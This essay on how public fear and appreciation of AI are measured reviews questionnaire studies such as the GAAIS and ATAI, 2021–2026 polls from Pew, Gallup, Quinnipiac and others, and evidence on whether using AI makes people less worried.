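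Suppose liking AI and fearing it are exact opposites, but some people tend to agree with any statement they read, whether it calls AI exciting or sinister, and others tend to disagree with every statement. These habits push the two scores up or down together, so a correlation that should be −1 moves towards zero, and a factor analysis finds two attitudes when there is only one.

Researchers can test for this by adding a separate wording factor to a model with one general attitude. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, did so with 490 Americans and a questionnaire of six favourable and six unfavourable statements. A model with only one factor fitted badly, but adding a factor for the unfavourable statements made the fit good. The general attitude accounted for 79% of the variation the answers shared, and the wording factor for 21%. Stein and colleagues concluded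 that people have essentially one attitude to AI, running from aversion to enthusiasm, and that scales like the GAAIS measure its two ends.

This is a serious challenge, but the analysis can't separate the effect of wording from fear. Answers to the unfavourable statements were related in a way that the general attitude didn't explain. Stein and colleagues attribute this to wording, while Schepman and Rodway would probably attribute it to a negative attitude. The results fit either explanation because the unfavourable statements differ from the others in both wording and content.

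A better test would include unfavourable statements about usefulness, such as "AI will never be of much use", and favourable statements about fear, such as "Nothing about AI frightens me". The first statement should group with "AI will destroy humankind" if wording drives the answers, and with the other statements about usefulness if content does.

*A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer* (Wagman, 1983) came close to this design. It gave 121 Illinois undergraduates 100 statements about computers, pairing each favourable statement with an unfavourable one. The factors formed by topic. The accuracy factor, for example, included greater trust in computer-counted votes and, counted in reverse, the view that computers can never match trained people at keeping financial records. So favourable and unfavourable wording doesn't automatically split people's answers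 in two. But Wagman had few respondents for so many statements, and only 32 of the 100 clearly belonged to just one factor.

The ATAI's correlations with willingness to use AI products don't rule out the wording explanation. Among the Germans, willingness to use a self-driving car correlated at 0.47 with acceptance and −0.25 with fear. For Apple's voice assistant Siri, the figures were 0.31 and −0.12. If fear were simply the opposite of acceptance, the figures in each pair should be about the same size. But a habit of agreeing would produce the same imbalance. People with that habit say yes to trusting AI, fearing it and using the car, which strengthens the link between acceptance and willingness and weakens the one between fear and willingness.

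Question wording probably explains some of the gap between the two scores, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it. A tendency to agree or disagree with statements regardless of their content would make the two attitudes look more separate than they are, so correcting for it would move the correlation further from zero.

### One line or two, or eight

Psychologists had the same dispute about computers. Many older questionnaires scored people's attitudes on a single scale from hostile to favourable. In 1994 Brock and Sulsky proposed two scales instead, one for seeing the computer as a beneficial tool and one for seeing it as an autonomous entity. These are similar to Lee's two dimensions.

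Naumann, Richter and colleagues tested both ideas in *From Theories of Attitude Representation to Questionnaire Design*. They divided attitudes to computers by whether they were positive or negative, whether they concerned personal experience or effects on society, and whether they concerned work and learning or entertainment and communication. They gave the resulting eight scales to 232 German speakers, mostly students, and 251 English-speaking internet users.

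They first tried a model in which the good and bad scales on the same topic were perfect opposites, with a correlation of −1, but it fitted much worse than a model that let the correlations vary. The correlations between matching scales ranged from −0.46 to −0.69 in the German sample and from −0.55 to −0.70 in the English one. These figures allow for measurement error, so the fair comparison is with −0.57 for the GAAIS, not −0.48.

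A correlation of −1 between fear and acceptance scores is easy to rule out, because it takes only a few people who tend to agree with any statement. The online version also put each scale on its own page, which may have encouraged people to answer all the statements on a page alike.

The two-line model also failed. Merging two topics, such as personal experience and effects on society, worsened the fit about as much as treating good and bad as opposites. Someone could enjoy working with a computer and still think that computers were bad for society. Naumann and colleagues therefore kept all eight scales. Their result is a good reason to distrust any single score for fear of AI, even one measured separately from appreciation.

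The dispute over whether to use one scale or two has continued with AI. *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)* tested 96 statements on 604 American adults and, using a different statistical method (Rasch analysis), produced separate positive and negative scales. *Measuring Public Opinion Towards Artificial Intelligence* (2025) returned to a single scale, with six statements. Like Pew's question about excitement and concern, such a scale cannot distinguish people who feel strongly both ways from people who feel little either way. Schepman and Rodway advise against adding their two scores together, as *Determinants of medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (2026) notes.

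### Who scores high on fear

In Schepman and Rodway's second British sample, age, gender, education and computer skills together explained 14% of the variation in positive scores but only 2.5% of the variation in negative scores, which measure fear. If the negative score were only the positive score in reverse, these traits should have predicted both equally well.

Agreeable people (kind, respectful and trusting) and conscientious people (organised and responsible) were less negative about AI than others, but no more positive about it. Trust in other people predicted only the positive score. Distrust of corporations predicted both scores, but was about twice as strongly related to the negative one. Schepman and Rodway suggest that the public may credit people in general with AI's benefits and blame companies for its drawbacks. If so, part of the fear of AI is fear of the companies that own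 it. But two of the eight negative statements are about spying and unethical organisations, so the negative score was bound to have some connection with distrust of corporations.

These differences are uncertain. For agreeableness, conscientiousness and trust in people, the margins of error for the two scores overlap, so a trait that clearly predicts one score may also weakly predict the other. Conscientious people may also be less inclined to agree with questionnaire statements, regardless of their content.

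In a sample of 298 Americans, Stein and colleagues also found that agreeable people had a more positive attitude to AI. Because their questionnaire gives a single score, it can't show whether these people liked AI more or feared it less.

The 2025 American study of the singularity adds two possible predictors of negative views. More religious people expected worse consequences (a correlation of 0.21), but religiosity was almost unrelated to the good consequences they expected (0.04). People without programming skills also expected more harm than programmers did, and about as much benefit. Coelho and colleagues tested dozens of correlations with only 159 participants, so they could have found links this weak by chance.

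Results on gender differences conflict. In one study, women feared the singularity more than men did, but their general attitude to AI did not differ significantly from men's. On the ATAI, men were more accepting than women, but the two groups did not differ significantly in fear. The GAAIS gave a similar result. The results may conflict because students rating today's products and adults imagining a superhuman machine are afraid of different things.

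## AI use and worry in national surveys, 2021 to 2026

Questionnaires like the GAAIS compare people at one moment. National pollsters usually ask only a question or two about feelings towards AI, but they repeat the same question for years. If using AI made people much less worried, national worry should have fallen as use spread, but in the United States it has not.

### The American trend

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether AI makes them more excited or more concerned. The answers in the table come from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the exact dates come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The last column comes from other Pew surveys in the same years.

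| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

The latest survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The 2021 question included a short description of AI programs, which Pew later dropped. The change probably made little difference, since the 2022 result was almost the same.

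Of the 15-point rise in concern, 14 points came between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, and August 2023. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023. Their own experience of it could explain the whole rise only if at least 14 of every 18 users became mainly concerned within those months. Some people had tried other chatbots, but many of the newly concerned had probably only heard or read about chatbots. ChatGPT use then more than doubled, while concern stayed between 50% and 52%.

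Two-thirds of the 2023 shift came from the middle category, which fell by ten points. Many of the people who moved had therefore probably been both excited and concerned, and they may have continued to find AI useful.

The overall share of Americans answering "more concerned" has been flat since 2023, but between 2024 and 2026 it rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The question also cannot measure growing worry among people who already answer "more concerned". The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, a clear increase in one fear of social upheaval that barely shows in answers to the general question. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) also reports growing worry that AI is moving too fast. Gallup (2026)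 found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys that asked different questions. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the percentages varied, partly because many people choose a middle answer if there is one.

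### What a rise in use should do to worry

According to Gottfried and colleagues, chatbot use rose from 33% of American adults in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. An invented example gives an idea of how much this could be expected to reduce worry. Suppose that 40% of users and 56% of non-users worry about AI, and that new users become exactly as calm as existing ones. Total worry is then the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

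- With 33% using chatbots: 0.33 × 40% + 0.67 × 56% = 50.7%
- With 49% using chatbots: 0.49 × 40% + 0.51 × 56% = 48.2%

Even if use caused all of a 16-point gap in worry between users and non-users, it would lower national worry by only about two and a half points, roughly the margin of error for the difference between two polls the size of Pew's latest. Pew's figure for concern actually went from 51% to 52%.

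One possible explanation is that chatbots do calm people, but something else, such as a wave of layoffs, made everyone more worried at the same time. Worry would have to rise by about four points among both users and non-users to bring the invented country from 48.2% to 52%.

Another is selection, which can change the gap in worry between users and non-users even if use has no effect on worry. If the new users were typical non-users, 56% of them worry, so worry among users rises from 40% to 45%. If they were less worried than most non-users, and only 40% of them worry, then worry stays at 40% among users and rises to 61% among the remaining non-users. The gap shrinks in the first case and grows in the second, but in both cases nobody has changed their mind and total worry stays at 50.7%.

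So the flat trend is weak evidence against a small calming effect but better evidence against a very large one. If chatbots had removed all worry from the new users in this example, total worry would have fallen by nine points, to about 42%. The trend would have stayed flat only if something else had raised worry by the same amount.

Pollsters also measure use in different ways. In 2024 Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. In 2026 it asked whether people ever use one, so someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up might have said yes in 2024 and no in 2026. More people report using AI when asked about AI in general than when asked about chatbots. In February 2026 YouGov (2026), a polling company, found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly. Pew's figure from the same month was 49%, and the gap between 49% and 63% is almost as large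 as the whole rise in Pew's series.

### When use and worry rise together

Use and worry have sometimes increased together. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on telephone interviews with 1,397 American adults between 19 and 23 March 2026. Several of the questions repeated ones from April 2025:

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
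| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI will make their own job obsolete (employed people) | 21% | 30% |

People starting to use AI can't explain the whole rise in worry, because the share who had never used it fell by only six points while the share who expected more harm than good rose by 11. Existing users may have become more worried as they used AI for more things. Some of the change also came from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion on harm and good fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by just four points.

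A common cause could also have raised both use and worry. When AI improves, it becomes more useful to accountants and more likely to replace them. An accountant may then use it more and worry more, but would have worried just as much after only reading about the improvement. National totals don't show whether the same people changed in both ways. Retired teachers could have started using chatbots while truck drivers started to fear for their jobs. Pollsters could check this by interviewing the same people again, but a common cause might still explain the result.

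Quinnipiac also asked about excitement and concern in separate questions. It found that 35% of adults were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both. If the two feelings were unrelated, 28% would be both.

Excitement and strong concern about AI are both more common among people who say they know a great deal about it (44% excited, 50% very concerned) than among those who say they know hardly anything (12% and 31%). This would be odd if one feeling were simply the absence of the other. However, 36% of those who say they know a great deal are not excited at all, compared with 24% of those who say they know "a good amount", so this first group may be partly a mixture of enthusiasts and opponents. It is also small, at roughly 200 people, and some of them may have read a lot about AI because it already worried them.

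A Swiss study measured a different attitude, acceptance of decisions made by AI, before and after chatbots first spread. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner.

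The average share of "not acceptable at all" answers across the seven decisions rose from 24% to 30%. The average share who wanted only a human to decide rose from 18% to 26%. By the second survey, 45% of respondents had at least tried ChatGPT, including 15% who used it regularly.

But support for a human decision with advice from an AI system was almost unchanged (42% and then 41%). Support for letting an AI system decide with a human checking fell from 30% to 26%. Many Swiss respondents apparently still thought AI was useful as an adviser but had become less willing to let it decide.

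These answers are weak evidence about fear of superhuman machines, because Baumann and colleagues told respondents to consider current systems and their obvious further developments, not fictional machines such as Skynet and HAL 9000. The study also can't show that using ChatGPT lowered acceptance. Someone who caught ChatGPT inventing a fact might well object to AI deciding on therapy, but so might someone who had only read about such errors, and the share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI tripled over the period. University graduates remained about as accepting as before, while people with less education became more critical. Graduates probably took up ChatGPT faster, so use alone doesn't easily explain this difference.

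More use might also fail to reduce worry because people worry more about society than about themselves. In an early 2026 YouGov survey, 30% of Americans thought AI had been good for their own lives and 26% thought it had been bad. For society, 29% thought the effect had been good and 43% bad. Similarly, 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned about their own jobs. People who use a chatbot learn whether it helps with their emails, but very little about what will happen to employment in ten years. They could therefore come to appreciate AI more without getting any evidence against their main fear.

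### How many people fear extinction

The share of Americans who fear that AI will cause human extinction depends on the question. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were concerned about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned). At least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people.

YouGov asked 1,110 adults about the same possibility in late 2024, and the total was 36%, according to the marketing site MarketingProfs. YouGov reported that the total rose again during 2025. Pew's figure for general concern hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, so fear of extinction and general worry about AI do not always change together.

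In its early 2026 survey of 2,177 citizens, YouGov found 41% concerned, but this time the question was about "a technology" and did not name AI. People worried about nuclear weapons could also have said yes. Since AI is a technology, the figure for AI alone should logically have been no higher than 41%, but a question that names AI could still get a higher figure, because the name can remind people of a danger they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. To measure the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to split a sample randomly between the two versions.

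Fewer people say that extinction is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. This is consistent with the higher figures for concern, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, such as a house fire.

The same poll suggests that this fear has little influence on which issues voters consider most important. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, while 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. That leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expect extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and with percentages this small, rounding could explain the difference. Voters may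 think the danger is far in the future, doubt that politicians can prevent it, or have given the pollster an answer they don't fully believe.

None of these questions measures fear of losing control of AI separately from other fears. People who worry about extinction might expect terrorists to use an obedient AI to design a virus, and people who fear disobedient AI might expect it to do great damage without killing everyone. Few of the Claude users Anthropic interviewed named existential risk or uncontrollable AI among their worries. They are not a sample of the public, but their answers suggest that many people who say they worry about extinction when asked wouldn't bring it up themselves.

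People who know more about AI, or say they do, do not seem to fear extinction less. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all adults. In 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, close to the 41% of all Americans. In 1963, Lee had found almost no unease among educated people who worked directly with computers. Using a computer could correct the mistaken idea that it could think, but the fear of extinction is a prediction about machines that nobody has built yet, so working in technology can't correct it.

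### Do countries that know AI better worry less?

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, put Pew's question on excitement and concern to people in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. They surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States and used Pew's own panel for Americans. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. They also asked how much people had heard or read about AI. Here are eight of the countries:

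| Country | Have heard a lot about AI | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% | 37% | 10% |
| Greece | 34% | 47% | 39% | 10% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 53% | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Israel | 36% | 21% | 34% | 29% |
| India | 14% | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 61% | 22% |

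Americans and Germans had heard similar amounts about AI, but Americans were far more likely to be mainly concerned about it. Brazilians had heard much less and were almost as concerned as Americans. Across all 25 countries, the correlation between having heard a lot about AI and being mainly concerned is about +0.36, which could easily be chance with so few countries.

Part of the correlation also comes from people who didn't answer. About a quarter of respondents in India gave no answer on excitement and concern, which lowers India's figure for concern. Counting only the people who answered in each country reduces the correlation to about +0.23. So there is no sign here that publics who have heard more about AI worry less, and only a weak sign that they worry more.

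*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) shows, however, that within many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to be mainly excited. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. The patterns within and between countries can differ because countries also differ in wealth, politics and experience with technology. People in richer countries had heard much more about AI (a correlation of 0.81 with income per person), so any effect of awareness is hard to separate from the effects of wealth.

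Most South Koreans had some concern about AI, despite the country's low figure for concern. Only 16% were mainly concerned, but another 61% were equally concerned and excited.

Ipsos avoids this problem by asking separately whether AI products make people excited and whether they make people nervous. Across the countries it surveys, the share who felt nervous rose to 52% in 2025, according to the research institute Stanford HAI (2026). In Ipsos's 2026 survey, people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to be excited, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Excitement therefore tends to be higher in the regions where nervousness is lower, although Ipsos also says that many individuals feel both.

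In an invented example, 70% of people in one country are excited about AI and 40% are nervous, while in a second country of the same size 40% are excited and 60% are nervous. If the two feelings are unrelated within each country, 28% of people in the first and 24% in the second feel both. The more excited country is the less nervous one, but across both populations combined, the correlation between excitement and nervousness is only about −0.06. Country averages therefore can't show whether an excited person is less likely to be nervous.

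The choice of question also affects whether people appear worried or hopeful about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, concern was more common than excitement in 23 of the 25 countries, with Israel and South Korea as the exceptions. Gallup found almost the reverse in 2026, when positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. The two organisations' different questions and sets of countries are a more likely explanation than a worldwide change of mood within about a year.

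Figures on actual use would give the best comparison. In Gallup's survey, adoption varied widely between countries, yet optimism exceeded concern almost everywhere (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). A country evidently doesn't need heavy use to be hopeful about AI. Western countries were among the more worried. Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries found pessimism about jobs and inequality alongside a mix of excitement and concern (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than those in middle-income countries (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). Workers in rich countries may do more of the office work that chatbots can take over, or they may have more to lose.

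Trust in government may explain some of the differences too. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and few people in either country were mainly concerned about AI. Almost half of Greeks were mainly concerned, and only 22% trusted their country to regulate it effectively. Poushter and colleagues found that people who were enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to have this trust. Trusting the government may leave people free to enjoy AI, but people who like AI may also see less need for strict rules and so be easier to satisfy.

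## Differences between people who use AI and people who do not

Even if using AI made people much calmer about it, the effect would barely show in national totals. It would be clearer in a comparison of users with non-users, and pollsters have found large differences between these groups. In Gallup's *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?* (2025), Americans chose between two descriptions of AI. One called it "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives. The other called it very different from earlier technologies and a threat to humans and society. Overall, 49% chose each, but 71% of people who use generative AI daily chose the first, compared with 35% of people who never use it.

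The two descriptions mix novelty with danger, so someone who thinks AI is unlike anything before it and will do enormous good has no suitable answer. They also don't specify which harm people have in mind. Still, other pollsters have found similar gaps using different questions. In Britain, 56% of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk, compared with 26% of weekly users, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025).

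The American research organisation NORC divided people more finely, by how often they use AI in their personal lives. The figures below come from a November 2025 poll of 1,090 adults, reported in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

| Personal use of AI | Trust information from AI (some or a lot) | AI will make US society worse over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 65% |
| Occasional | 56% | 63% |
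| Weekly | 73% | 47% |
| Daily | 80% | 31% |

Occasional users trust AI's answers far more than people who never use it, but they are almost as pessimistic about society. Trusting the answers is close to appreciating AI's usefulness, so occasional use seems to go with much more appreciation but hardly any less fear. Pessimism is clearly lower only among weekly and daily users.

### What predicts worry among workers

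The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, surveyed over 1,500 workers for *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*. It found that 42% called AI a threat to the availability or quality of jobs in general, and 24% called it a threat to their own career. Workers who don't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to see a threat to jobs, and 18 points more likely to see one to their own career. A third of the workers were non-users, so roughly 63% of non-users and 32% of users saw a threat to jobs, and about 36% and 18%, respectively, saw one to their own career.

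EIG then asked how much of the variation in worry each of several things could explain. This is hard to work out because the explanations overlap. Suppose that AI use alone explains 10% of the variation in worry and pessimism alone explains 12%, but that the two together explain only 18%, because pessimists are less likely to use AI. If we enter use into the calculation first, it gets credit for 10% and pessimism adds 8%. If we enter pessimism first, it gets 12% and use adds 6%. EIG's method, a Shapley decomposition, takes the average over every possible order:

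- Use: (10 + 6) / 2 = 8%
- Pessimism: (12 + 8) / 2 = 10%

Use then gets 8/18 of the credit, or 44%, and pessimism gets 56%.

In EIG's data, AI use was the strongest single predictor of worry about jobs in general, accounting for 37% to 38% of the predictive power. Four attitudes together accounted for about 47%, or about 12% each. These were the belief that good jobs are hard to find, the belief that America no longer values hard work, dissatisfaction with one's career and an unfavourable view of capitalism. Characteristics such as age, income, education and party accounted for 16% to 17%. The results for worry about one's own career were nearly the same.

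EIG writes that the beliefs explain "about 47 percent of worries", but the three shares add up to 100%, so this is 47 percent of the variation that the model explains. Most of the variation in worry may lie outside it. If the 31 points is a simple difference between users and non-users, use on its own explains about 9% of the variation in worry about jobs and about 4% for people's own careers, because many users are worried and many non-users are not.

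The large share attributed to pessimism also needs some caution, because saying that good jobs are hard to find is close to the answer EIG was trying to predict. And a decomposition can't show what causes what. If pessimism about work discourages people from trying AI, some of the share attributed to AI use is due to pessimism.

### Wide gaps on benefits, narrow ones on jobs and privacy

A single question about threat can't show whether users are calmer about everything or only some things. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans what effect AI would have over ten years in 13 areas, some in February and March 2026 and others in June and July. It counted people as non-users if they had not used AI in the past month, and as heavy users if they had used it many times or almost every day. The table gives some of the results from the center's *Artificial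 Intelligence* (2026).

| Expected effect of AI on | Positive: non-users | Positive: heavy users | Negative: non-users | Negative: heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research (spring) | 31% | 72% | 27% | 10% |
| Education and skills (summer) | 14% | 44% | 49% | 31% |
| Government services (spring) | 12% | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| The US overall (summer) | 9% | 29% | 54% | 29% |
| Children's safety online (summer) | 9% | 13% | 66% | 55% |
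| Mental health (spring) | 9% | 23% | 47% | 45% |
| Jobs (summer) | 7% | 16% | 58% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security (summer) | 6% | 7% | 68% | 69% |

Heavy users are far more hopeful than non-users about medicine and education, but just as likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy. Light users mostly fall in between. Each survey included only 200 to 250 non-users, so differences of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance. The gap in negative expectations for the country as a whole was 25 points in summer but 12 in spring.

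The gaps on jobs and privacy are slightly wider than they look, because heavy users expect the same harms as non-users but think they will be milder. On jobs, 41% of non-users expected a "very negative" effect, compared with 26% of heavy users. On privacy, the figures were 51% and 39%.

People who use AI worry about their own jobs about as much as people who don't. Among working people in the Annenberg survey, 46% of non-users, 39% of light users and 42% of heavy users worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. EIG did find a gap between users and non-users in how they saw AI's effect on their own careers, but it asked workers to choose between threat, opportunity and no effect, so someone who saw both a threat and an opportunity had to pick one. Annenberg asked only about worry. A heavy user who finds AI a great help at work and also fears for the job could answer "opportunity"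 to EIG and "worried" to Annenberg.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people who had used ChatGPT tended to recognise its benefits, while people who knew more about it saw greater risks. Gallup (2025) found that people who had used five or six AI-enabled products in the past week were more positive than others about AI in medicine (63%) but more negative about its effect on misinformation (75%).

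Annenberg didn't ask about loss of control or catastrophe, and there is little evidence on how these fears differ between users and non-users. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Quinnipiac had found in March that only 27% had never used AI tools. Even if all of those non-users were concerned, so were at least 63% of people who had used AI (46 of the other 73 in every hundred adults). This fear is therefore common among users, although non-users may still feel it more often.

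*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) provides a more direct comparison, but only for hypothetical machines that have experiences of their own. Members of the public who used generative AI more often were less likely to think that such machines would be more dangerous to humanity. Among AI researchers, use had no significant relation to this belief.

Fear of extinction can also rise sharply in one group but not in another that uses AI about as much. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans used chatbots in early 2026. Liberals and Democrats are not quite the same people, but such a small difference in use can hardly explain why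 fear rose among liberals and stayed level among conservatives.

### Three explanations of the gap

Using AI may calm people. EIG compares it to exposure therapy, in which patients get used to what they fear: people who use AI see its mistakes, or discover that it helps them with their work. Alternatively, people who are already calm may choose to use AI, which is selection. Or a third trait, such as a high income or an optimistic outlook, may make people both more likely to use AI and less afraid of it. These explanations predict different things:

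| Explanation | Fear before people start using AI | Fear after they start | Gap among people with similar incomes and outlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use calms people | Same as other people's | Falls | Remains |
| Calm people choose to use AI | Already lower | Unchanged | Remains |
| A third trait drives both | Already lower | Unchanged | Disappears |

A one-time survey can test only the last column. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) analyzes the link between AI use and attitudes in Pew data. It controls for age, income, education and politics, and still treats the result as non-causal. Experiments that give chatbots to randomly chosen people can test whether use itself lowers fear.

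Gallup's other comparisons suggest that learning about AI may not explain the whole gap. People who use smart devices, such as robotic vacuum cleaners, were roughly 20 points more likely than non-users to think that AI will benefit people, and the difference was similar for apps that recommend films or products. It was 27 points for virtual assistants such as Siri. Owning a robotic vacuum cleaner teaches people almost nothing about whether AI threatens society, so much of that 20-point gap probably comes from who buys such devices. Buyers may be richer or fonder of gadgets. However, some of them also use chatbots, which could have made them less worried about AI.

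Income is a plausible third trait. In EIG's survey, 72% of workers earning more than $50,000 a year used AI, compared with 64% of all workers. Those who earned less were also more likely to see AI as a threat. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), lower-income Americans also tended to see AI as a threat, while higher-income Americans tended to see it as a benefit. But in EIG's decomposition, all personal characteristics together accounted for less than half as much of the gap as use did, so income alone probably doesn't explain it. Outlook is a stronger candidate because it accounted for more of the gap than use did.

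Fear may also lead some people to avoid AI. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) analysed answers from 9,172 British adults in 2023 and 2024. Among men, 20.9% used generative AI for personal purposes at least weekly, compared with 15.5% of women, and the gap was widest among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health and the environment. Women's views of AI's risk to society were among the strongest predictors of whether they used it. Stephany and Duszynski suggest that some women avoid AI as a reasonable response to unsolved problems.

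The study matched people from the first survey with similar people from the second, rather than following the same people over time. It found that greater optimism went with larger increases in women's use of AI. Optimistic women may have been more likely to increase their use, but using AI could also have made women more optimistic. Non-users' stated reasons for not using AI are simpler evidence. The Tony Blair Institute found that the main barrier Britons named most often was distrust of AI's output, at 38%, though people can doubt the output without fearing AI.

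*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) offers better evidence than a single survey can that using AI makes people less worried about it. The study followed Chinese painters from 2022 to 2024. Over those years they came to rate AI as much better at reproducing an artistic style, became more willing to learn to use it and saw less risk in it. If they had simply feared whatever could do their work, they should have become more worried as AI improved. Because the study followed painters over time, a fixed trait such as an optimistic temperament can't explain the change. But it had no comparison group of painters who avoided AI, so the participants' worries might instead have faded because AI had become ordinary in their profession.

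Because 1,241 people took part in both the spring and summer Annenberg surveys, Annenberg could compare those who started using AI between the two surveys with those who did not, and check whether the new users had been calmer to begin with. But it published only the change for the whole group, whose expectations for the country hardly changed.

### Why heavy use has not calmed adults under 30

If using AI were the main influence on worry, the age groups that use it most should worry least. Pew's February 2026 survey shows no such pattern:

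| Age | Use chatbots | AI will be negative for society | AI will be negative for them personally | Not sure about society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 37% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 30% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 28% | 21% |

Older people are more often unsure about AI's effect on society, which lowers the percentage who expect a negative one. Among people who gave an opinion, 52% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 43% or 44% in each older group. AI use falls by almost two-thirds from age 30 to 65 and over, while pessimism stays about the same. Adults under 30 use AI the most and are the most pessimistic.

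In 2022, 29% of American adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share of any age group, according to McClain and Park. By June 2026, that share had risen to 55%, higher than among people aged 30 to 64 but slightly lower than among people over 65 (59%).

Young people could use AI more and worry more even if using it reduces worry, because they may have other reasons to worry. Suppose that using AI lowers the share of people who worry by 15 percentage points at every age, from 60% to 45% among the young and from 40% to 25% among the old. If 66% of the young and 23% of the old use AI, about 50% of the young worry, compared with 37% of the old.

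Young people who use AI daily are less likely to say it makes them anxious or angry than those who never use it, even though young adults as a whole are pessimistic about AI. In a Gallup survey of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29, reported in *The AI Paradox* (2026), 60% of those who never use AI said it made them anxious and 59% said it made them angry. Among daily users, the figures were 28% and 18%.

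Enthusiasm fell even among young people who use AI daily. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of daily users who felt excited about AI fell by 18 points to 44%, and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11 points to 38%. Their anxiety and anger hardly changed, so excitement can evidently fade without fear increasing. The daily users of 2026 may not be the same people as those of 2025, but overall use was steady, so reluctant new users are unlikely to explain the drop.

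The most common explanation for young people's pessimism is jobs. Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, told Axios (*Gen Z's fading AI hype*, 2026) that Gen Z's growing anger may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers, and noted that its oldest members are the angriest. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm employment, compared with 50% of people over 65.

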